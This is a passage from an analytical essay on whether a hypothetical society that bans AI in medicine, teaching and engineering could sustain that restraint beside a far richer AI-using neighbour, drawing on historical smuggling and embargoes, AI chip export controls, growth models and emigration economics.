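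Penalties could be severe. In 1667 the government executed Itō Kozaemon, a rich merchant from Hakata, for smuggling weapons to Korea. But some smugglers had powerful protectors. The lords of Satsuma sold far more Chinese goods than their licence covered, and in 1843 the shogun took the port of Niigata from another lord after officials twice uncovered Satsuma's smuggling there.

This smuggling coexisted with the restrictions for two centuries. Most of the contraband was the same silk, medicines and dried seafood that legal merchants handled, so it brought little Western machinery into Japan. Smugglers also had no reason to want open ports, which would have cut their prices to the legal level.

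### Napoleon's leaking blockade

Britain controlled the sea after 1805, so Napoleon tried to ruin its trade from the land. From November 1806 he banned France and the countries it dominated from buying British goods. This ban, known as the Continental System, depended on obedient customs officers from Spain to the Baltic. In 1807 Britain seized Heligoland, a small island off the German coast, and merchants filled it with sugar, coffee and cloth for smugglers to take ashore. Other goods came through Malta and Sweden, or went overland from Salonica through the Balkans to Vienna.

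Louis de Bourrienne, Napoleon's envoy in Hamburg, described smugglers bringing sugar into the city in carts, hidden under a thin layer of sand. When officers discovered this, the smugglers started using hearses, and the number of funerals in one suburb suddenly rose. Bourrienne probably knew smuggling well, since he took bribes, and Napoleon recalled him in disgrace in 1810.

Britain's exports of its own products fell from about £41 million in 1806 to £37 million in 1808, but rose to £48 million in 1810. Some of that growth came from new customers in Latin America. Exports fell to £33 million in 1811, after Napoleon tightened enforcement of his ban on British goods and the United States also stopped buying them.

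By then Napoleon had partly given in. In August 1810 he allowed imports of sugar, coffee and cotton at very high duties, which brought his treasury much of the money that smugglers had been making. Becker and colleagues would probably favour this change, since they argue that a tax on a legal good can reduce consumption more than a ban that is costly to enforce. Napoleon kept the ban on British manufactures and had soldiers burn them in public.

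Smuggling therefore weakened the Continental System, and Napoleon's efforts to stop it helped destroy the system. He annexed Holland in 1810, largely because his brother Louis, its king, tolerated trade with Britain, and soon took Hamburg and much of the German coast. At the end of that year Russia opened its ports to neutral ships, which often carried British goods. The resulting quarrel helped lead to Napoleon's disastrous invasion of Russia in 1812, and his armies' defeats eventually ended the system.

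The ban still had an effect despite the leaks. The economist Réka Juhász found that mechanised cotton spinning grew more in the parts of France where the blockade protected spinners more from British competition. A ban on software might likewise help Ostrey's human tutors if it raised the software's price, even if some still got in.

### Fourteen months of Jefferson's embargo

American ships trading with Europe risked seizure by both Britain and France. In December 1807, at President Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in American ports. Jefferson hoped to protect the ships and to hurt Britain enough that it would change its policy.

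The ban stopped most exports. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, reports that exports of American products fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. Some goods crossed Lake Champlain into Canada, but historians think the amount was small. Farmers who could not ship their cotton and flour had to sell at home, where the prices of the main export crops fell by about 27%. The prices of imported goods rose by about a third.

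Irwin used these prices to calculate the country's loss. At embargo prices, the goods that Americans imported for $85 million in 1807 would have cost $113 million, while the exports and shipping that earned them $91 million would have brought in only $66 million, leaving a gap of $47 million between the two. Irwin then subtracted about $14 million, mainly for customs revenue on goods that still arrived and for the savings people made by switching to other goods. The remaining loss was $33 million, or about 5% of national income. In an earlier draft, Irwin (2001) put the cost at 8%.

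Few people smuggled goods in, partly because import prices rose only modestly. Ships already abroad could bring cargoes home until well into 1808, and some domestic workshops increased production. If a smuggler could sell for only a third more than the old price, losing more than one cargo in four would have made smuggling unprofitable, even without a fine. By late 1808 imports were scarcer, merchants expected repeal, and more of them broke the law.

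But the embargo ended because it lost political support, not because of smuggling. The House of Representatives had backed it by 82 votes to 45 in December 1807, but voted 82 to 33 against keeping it in February 1809. Support among New England's members fell from 19 to one, and some New Englanders talked of leaving the Union. Britain still had not changed its policy. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, had warned in 1794 that an embargo might cause disorder and drive the government to "a disgraceful retreat".

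Japan put up with a similar or larger loss for two centuries, but almost nobody there could remember the trade it had given up, whereas Boston's shipowners could see their own ships sitting idle. A restraint may therefore be much easier to keep if a society adopts it before many people earn their living from the technology.

### AI chips in China

Since 2022 the United States has forbidden companies to sell China the most advanced chips for training and running AI. This is not a case of China restraining itself, because the Chinese government wants its companies to have powerful AI.

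Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad together probably make up almost half of that computing power. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

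That same week, Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but did not learn how many chips had reached China, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). In November, the United States had begun requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Smuggling has clearly weakened these controls but not ended them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A rich technology company will pay that much for a chip it badly needs. By the formula, smugglers with no other costs could break even at these prices while losing a third to a half of their shipments.

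Ostrey would have a big advantage over the United States in enforcing its ban. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so American officials have to stop the chips in warehouses in third countries. They can do little once a chip reaches a Chinese data centre. Ostrey's inspectors could enter any building in Ostrey, and most of the neighbours would support them. But Ostrey shares an open border with the seller, Calder, which has no reason to search lorries on their way out.

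### Copies, wires and power stations

The formula doesn't hold for software, because a smuggler needs to bring in only one copy. Suppose ten people each try to carry a forbidden program into Ostrey and officers catch 80% of such attempts. There is still an 89% chance that at least one copy gets through (1 − 0.8¹⁰). After that, people can copy it for almost nothing, so the price falls instead of rising fivefold. Knowledge spreads in a similar way, as when Samuel Slater memorized Britain's spinning methods and left the country.

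People can use some foreign services without bringing anything into the country. A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, so the United States announced new limits on such access in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). When a student in Ostrey logs in to a tutor that runs in Calder, customs officers have nothing to seize. Ostrey could block the website and the payments, but the ban would work much better if Calder's companies agreed to turn away Ostrey's residents. Even a willing company may struggle to tell who its users are, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

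Leaked knowledge does not end a restraint by itself. Dutch books, for example, changed little in most Japanese workshops. An engineer in Ostrey can know exactly how Calder's medical software works, but no one breaks a rule until someone uses the software on a patient.

A technology that needs a large plant gives a government many more chances to enforce its ban. A smuggled phone has to get past customs only once, and is then easy to hide. A reactor or a big data centre needs land, builders, deliveries of parts and a heavy power line, and it stays in one place for years. If inspectors had only a 20% chance of noticing it each year, they would have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years, and the owner would then lose the whole investment. Grunewald shows how hard such things are to hide with the example of a company in Bangkok that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers.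 These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, so it was reasonable to suspect that the servers had gone somewhere else.

A ban on training the most advanced AI could therefore be enforced fairly well, because training takes enormous amounts of computing power. A ban on using AI would be harder to enforce once a good model could run on an ordinary laptop. Ostrey's inspectors could check that every school had human teachers, but could rarely find out which pupils had a software tutor at home.

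## Would these pressures be stronger or weaker after AGI?

How many families in Ostrey would want a forbidden software tutor depends partly on how far ahead Calder gets. Suppose two societies start with equal incomes and grow for 30 years, one at 2% a year and the other at 10%. The slower society's income nearly doubles, to 1.8 times its starting level, but the faster one's grows to 17.4 times, leaving the slower society with about a tenth of its neighbour's income. Ostrey starts with a quarter of Calder's income, so at these rates it would end up with less than 3%.

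After AGI, people in Ostrey would be richer than ever, which is the main reason to think the pull would weaken. But visiting a cousin in Calder would also be more of a shock than ever, which is the main reason to think it would grow stronger.

### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, describes how AGI could change this. When machines do the work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which are in effect more workers, so it may grow faster as it gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

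Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years and k sets the speed. Suppose one bloc of countries starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, and that they initially grow by 6% and 4% a year (k = 0.001).

| Year | Leading bloc | Rest of the world | Leading bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
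| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so growth would have to slow before then. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%, though Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise that to around 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

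Davidson's main reason for doubting that a leader could outgrow the world is that its technology would spread. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. To stay ahead, a leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad and keep foreigners from getting even one robot to take apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to use them, and foreign factories would make many of the new machines. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread.

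Ostrey has chosen not to copy Calder's technology, so its income would not catch up even if that technology spread to other countries. But the spread would still make Ostrey safer. If five countries can make Calder's medicines, Ostrey has five possible suppliers, whereas it may have only one if Calder has outgrown everyone.

### Leads that feed themselves

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled a similar contest for RAND, an American research organisation. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps widening by itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance through policy. The model tracks the gap in the quality of the two sides' AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z. Without the initial head start and the limits on hardware, it comes down to

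yearly change in x = ax + βz

yearly change in z = ρx + dz.

The numbers a and d are negative if the follower tends to catch up. β measures how much the leader improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. Even if a and d are both negative, the lead grows when βρ exceeds ad. Suppose each gap would fade by about 20% a year if left alone, so that ad is 0.04. The lead disappears if β and ρ are both 0.1, because βρ is then 0.01, but it grows if they are both 0.3, because βρ is then 0.09. The lead can also grow if a is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research itself.

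Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The two sides converged in 20 to 24% of runs, and the gap widened in the rest. The leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital moved. In the other runs where the gap widened, the leader was still pulling away after 20 years but was only about 30% richer on average.

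These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so in more than 60% of the runs AI sped up its own improvement by assumption. Those runs made up 96% of the ones that reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who thinks such self-improvement is unlikely should expect far fewer extreme gaps.

The model also leaves out most of what matters to Ostrey. Capital can move between the two sides, but they do not trade goods or services, and nobody migrates. Sytsma points out that both sides might benefit if the leader exported its AI-made products, and that emigration could worsen a struggling region's problems. Ostrey would experience both effects. Sytsma also stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce others.

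### What partial restraint costs

Ostrey could let its doctors use AI as an assistant and forbid only systems that work on their own. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates what an advanced economy would give up by limiting AI this way. It compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI can replace workers and researchers, using 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045.

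| Use of AI | Average growth a year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Assistive only | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Autonomous | 5.8% | 3.68 |

On average, the autonomous economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as the assistive one, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average considerably. At the median growth rates, 4.6% for the autonomous economy and 2.0% for the assistive one, the autonomous economy would be only about 1.7 times as large.

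In this model, a country cannot keep up with Calder by using a little autonomous AI. Growth barely improves when AI does less than a quarter of the research, but when it does more than 90%, the economy grows over 25 percentage points faster by 2045. The first two rows show that once Ostrey has refused autonomous AI, also refusing assistive AI lowers its output by only about 3%. That figure depends on people remaining the bottleneck, and it is close to one of the more cautious forecasts, by the economist Daron Acemoglu.

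Sytsma also estimates that the other benefits of restraint, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the lost growth. That is 10 to 23% of the assistive economy's output over the whole period. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the benefits would need to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times 2025 output. Sytsma considers the first range fairly modest compared with the risk of a catastrophe. Ostrey's voters already accept a much larger income gap for the sake of human doctors and teachers.

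But this calculation is for a single planner who chooses for everyone, whereas each person in Ostrey can decide to leave. It also leaves out trade and the spread of technology.

### Does a wider gap always pull harder?

Extra money usually matters less to people who already have plenty. The formula that Sytsma uses for the planner is a standard way to express this:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is income and u is how well off it makes someone. When γ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of c. A higher γ means that extra money loses its value faster. The table applies it to someone who could move from Ostrey to Calder, first with today's incomes and then after 30 years of growth at 2% and 10%. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

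| γ | Gain from moving today | Gain from moving in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 3.65 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

If γ is 1, the pull more than doubles. If it is 3, the pull falls by two thirds, because people in Ostrey already have most of what they want. The two effects cancel out when γ is about 1.7. Economists often use values between 1 and 3, so either answer is defensible. If leaving friends and home is as painful as it is now, more people would leave if γ is 1 and fewer if it is 3.

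A wider gap can also make leaving harder, as it may have for young Amish people. Ostrey's schools are much better than Amish ones, but even a good engineer might feel lost in a country where nobody has needed an engineer for 20 years.

This argument is weakest for medicine. A third car is worth less than a second, but people are unlikely to care less about staying alive because they are comfortable. If Calder's doctors could cure most cancers or slow ageing, a mother in Ostrey who had never wanted Calder's wages might move there immediately to get her sick child treated.

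The number of people who would face that choice depends on the form of the treatment. Ostrey can import a pill or a vaccine for a human doctor to prescribe, but it could not import a treatment that needed software to monitor the patient and adjust the dose every hour. Its patients could travel to Calder for such treatments, as the Amish use ordinary American hospitals. This would save lives and keep the rule in force at home, but patients who came back cured would give others a strong reason to oppose it.

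### Companions and persuasion

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, including for political reasons. People may come to rely on AI at work, credit it with saving lives, or use it as a companion. Any government that then wanted to limit it would face popular opposition. Barnett considers such dependence difficult to reverse. Ostrey has an advantage because it refused early, before most of its people had anything to lose.

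AI companies may also use their own systems to win people over. Barnett cites one case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that set out to discredit critics of the industry. An AI companion from Calder would be more like the relatives who visited East Germans than the television they watched, because it could answer questions. It could also speak in the local accent, at any hour, for as long as someone wanted to talk.

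AI entertainment might instead reduce emigration. Carvalho expects people to spend much of their lives in virtual worlds made to suit them, and fears that this will pacify them. Carvalho notes that American teenagers already spend 4.8 hours a day on social media. Western television seems to have made young East Germans more content with life at home, so Calder's virtual worlds might keep Ostrey's young people from moving. But those who stayed might spend little time on the life that the rule exists to protect.

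### Buying the land

Carvalho describes how AI companies might use their profits and cheap capital to buy land, energy suppliers and other firms until they own much of the economy, without needing force. If Calder has 30 million people, its economy is already 40 times as large as Ostrey's. If Calder then grows at 10% a year and Ostrey at 2%, it would be about 385 times as large after 30 years. Suppose all of Ostrey's land and buildings are worth four years of Ostrey's income. Buying them would cost about 10% of Calder's yearly income today, but about 1% after 30 years.

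Ostrey could forbid such sales. On the Åland Islands, a self-governing part of Finland, people generally need a special right of domicile to buy land. But a farmer who could get ten times the local price for a field would have good reason to campaign against a ban, and so would the farmer's children. Without a ban, young couples in Ostrey would have to outbid investors from Calder to buy a house.

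### What would Ostrey still have to sell?

The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay on AI and the global poor, argues that automation could destroy the usual route out of poverty. Most countries that became rich started by making clothes with cheap labour. If robots can make clothes for less, people will stop buying them from poor countries, though those countries could still sell their natural resources.

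This is fairly good news for Ostrey, which exports timber and fish. If Calder's people kept spending the same share of their income on Ostrey's timber, and the harvest could not grow, the timber's price would rise more than 17-fold in 30 years. Ostrey could then buy far more medicine for each tree. But if Calder developed a better material than wood, the price might collapse, and Ostrey would be in the same position as the Choctaw when deer became scarce.

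High timber prices could also make a small group very rich, and that group might prefer Calder's technology to Ostrey's rule. The Argument warns of a worse form of the "resource curse", in which rulers live off exports and neglect everyone else. When machines can cut the trees, whoever controls the government can sell logging rights without needing any workers.

### The comparison with colonised peoples

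Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst effects of AI may be what colonialism did to indigenous societies, many of which could no longer keep up work and rituals they had practised for thousands of years. Carvalho acknowledges that colonial governments took land and children and deliberately attacked religious customs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what contact would do without force.

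The mechanism Carvalho proposes could work peacefully, though. In 2023, a new version of Google DeepMind's coding system did better than 85% of contestants in programming competitions, whereas the earlier version had only matched the average contestant. A student who reads this may decide not to learn programming. With fewer good programmers, younger children have fewer people to learn from or admire, and firms have more reason to use the system.

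Ostrey is better protected from this than Calder. Its rule guarantees that a student who trains as a surgeon will have patients, while a student in Calder may see no point in starting. The greater risk to Ostrey's surgeons is losing respect. Carvalho gives the milder example of the samurai, whose skill with the sword mattered little after 1868, when Japan's new government could give conscripted peasants modern rifles. If people in Ostrey came to see their surgeons' work as a quaint and dangerous craft, talented students would choose other careers even though the jobs were secure.

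### Comfortable, stable and without influence

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht imagines countries that fall far behind without collapsing. They turn away from the best American AI, protect their own markets and make older kinds of goods at home. They might still export some handmade goods and attract tourists. Their people would become healthier and have more leisure, but more slowly than people elsewhere. These countries would have almost no influence on the rest of the world, and their exports would buy a shrinking share of what it produced.

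Leicht thinks this would be a terrible mistake, and compares it with an eighteenth-century society refusing the Industrial Revolution. Its people might have felt wise when they heard about the slums of Manchester, but they would have changed their minds when they learned about penicillin or faced a steel warship. In a peaceful world Ostrey would not have to worry about warships, but the lack of medicines like penicillin is a serious objection unless Ostrey can buy them.

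Leicht concedes that such an economy might be internally stable, though he doubts that isolation lasts. A firm that cannot use the best AI becomes uncompetitive and needs protection, and then the firms that buy from it need protection too. But many of his examples are countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, that protected their industries to catch up and always meant to rejoin the world market. Ostrey is not trying to catch up, and Tokugawa Japan kept its restrictions for two centuries.

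Leicht also points out that reopening becomes more painful as the outside world pulls further ahead. This could help the rule survive. When East Germany adopted the West German mark in 1990 and opened its market completely, its industrial output fell by more than half within about a year. Ostrey's teachers and factory workers would know that repealing the rule might put them out of work, and they could vote to keep it.

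### If Calder no longer wants immigrants

A rich country's appeal to emigrants matters less if the country won't let them in. The Argument predicts that opposition to immigration will surge once rich countries no longer need foreign workers, since voters have rarely wanted to pay benefits to foreigners.

This would protect Ostrey from emigration better than most exit restrictions do, without Ostrey having to guard its own border or punish anyone. But people who want Calder's way of life and cannot move there may try to bring it to Ostrey. In Hirschman's terms, they lose exit but keep voice, and they need only a majority to win a vote.

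### Gifts from a much richer neighbour

Calder might become so rich that it could meet Ostrey's needs with a tiny share of its income. Rich countries have recently given about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. If Calder gave that share to Ostrey after 30 years of faster growth, the gift would be larger than Ostrey's entire income. Supplying a few medicines and spare parts would cost far less. Outsiders would also have little reason to press Ostrey for its workers, since their own machines would be cheaper.

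The Argument finds few precedents for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which gives a society little reason to count on them. A society that lived on such gifts could also maintain its restraint only as long as the donors allowed it.

Some gifts create less dependence than others. If Calder sends Ostrey a shipment of medicine every month, it gains leverage that it may never intend to use. If it instead gives Ostrey the recipe and a factory that human chemists can run, Ostrey can keep making the medicine even after a quarrel. Ostrey might therefore do better to ask for simple, slightly outdated technology than for Calder's best.

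### Could AI keep the rule in place?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that reliably pursue the same goals for millions of years. Laws and values have usually drifted because leaders died, foreign powers intervened, or new technologies favoured people with other values. An AGI system does not age, and its makers can store an exact record of the goals they gave it, so it could apply a constitution the same way ten generations later.

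Ostrey could hardly use such a system on itself, because it would have to entrust its rule about human work to a machine, which many of its citizens would regard as the end of the rule. Later generations would also be unable to change a law their ancestors had locked in. A vote every generation, or individual choice of the kind the Amish allow, leaves the rule less secure but keeps the consent of the people who live under it.

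A system that bound Calder would be more useful. The main danger in restraint by permission is that a new government in Calder may break the old one's promises. If AGI could enforce a treaty on borders and medical supplies, Ostrey would no longer depend on Calder's goodwill. But the powerful states would have to agree to bind themselves, and Ostrey has almost nothing to persuade them with.

They might have their own reasons to agree. In the essay for Forethought, Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson does not find the argument decisive, since a bloc might share an ideology or be a single country whose government could prevent a split.

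### It depends on what the society has refused

Abundance is most likely to make restraint affordable when the technology a society refuses is not the source of the abundance. Suppose a society uses AGI freely but bans genetically modified crops, which makes its food 20% more expensive. For a household that spends a tenth of its income on food, the ban costs 2% of income. If the household's income then grows 17-fold and it eats much the same food, the cost falls to about 0.1% of income. Hardly anyone would emigrate or change their vote over a loss that small.

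A society that used AGI but refused treatments to slow ageing could be as rich as Calder and have no trouble staffing its hospitals. But everyone in it would grow old, and people who found the rule easy to support when they were young might abandon it one by one at 60 or 70, when the treatment was most tempting.

A society could restrict AI at several points. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. A society that refused to train such models could still use its neighbours' models and get most of the benefit, much as European farmers feed their animals genetically modified soy. It would depend on its suppliers, but its people would have little reason to leave. Ostrey's rule is at the other end of the range, because it forbids AI in the jobs where it would add most to income and health.

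Whether Ostrey's restraint achieves its purpose also depends on why its people refuse the technology. If they want human teachers because they value the relationship, they can have them whatever Calder does. But refusing advanced AI because it could kill everyone does little to protect them while Calder continues, however long they keep to it. Barnett argues that restraint for that reason has to be worldwide, with each country able to check on the others.

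### What respect would require of Calder

A trading partner can respect a society's border and still make its rules very hard to keep. Calder might never send its army into Ostrey, but its companies could offer every child there a free AI companion. To fully respect Ostrey's rules, Calder's companies would have to turn away users from Ostrey and keep making medicines that a human doctor can prescribe without software.

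This would cost a very rich country almost nothing. AGI might make it easier, since machines could keep producing old-fashioned medicines and spare parts for a few million customers whom no human-run company would bother to supply. It would also give Calder's companies a say in whether the rule survives, and some of them might see Ostrey as a market they had not yet won.

Ostrey could try to give Calder a stake in the arrangement. Leicht suggests that countries without leading AI companies offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models. The United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Ostrey could ask for medicines instead of models. Its rule covers doctors, teachers and engineers, so it would not forbid a data centre that served only customers abroad. But voters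 who dislike the machines might not want to live next to one.
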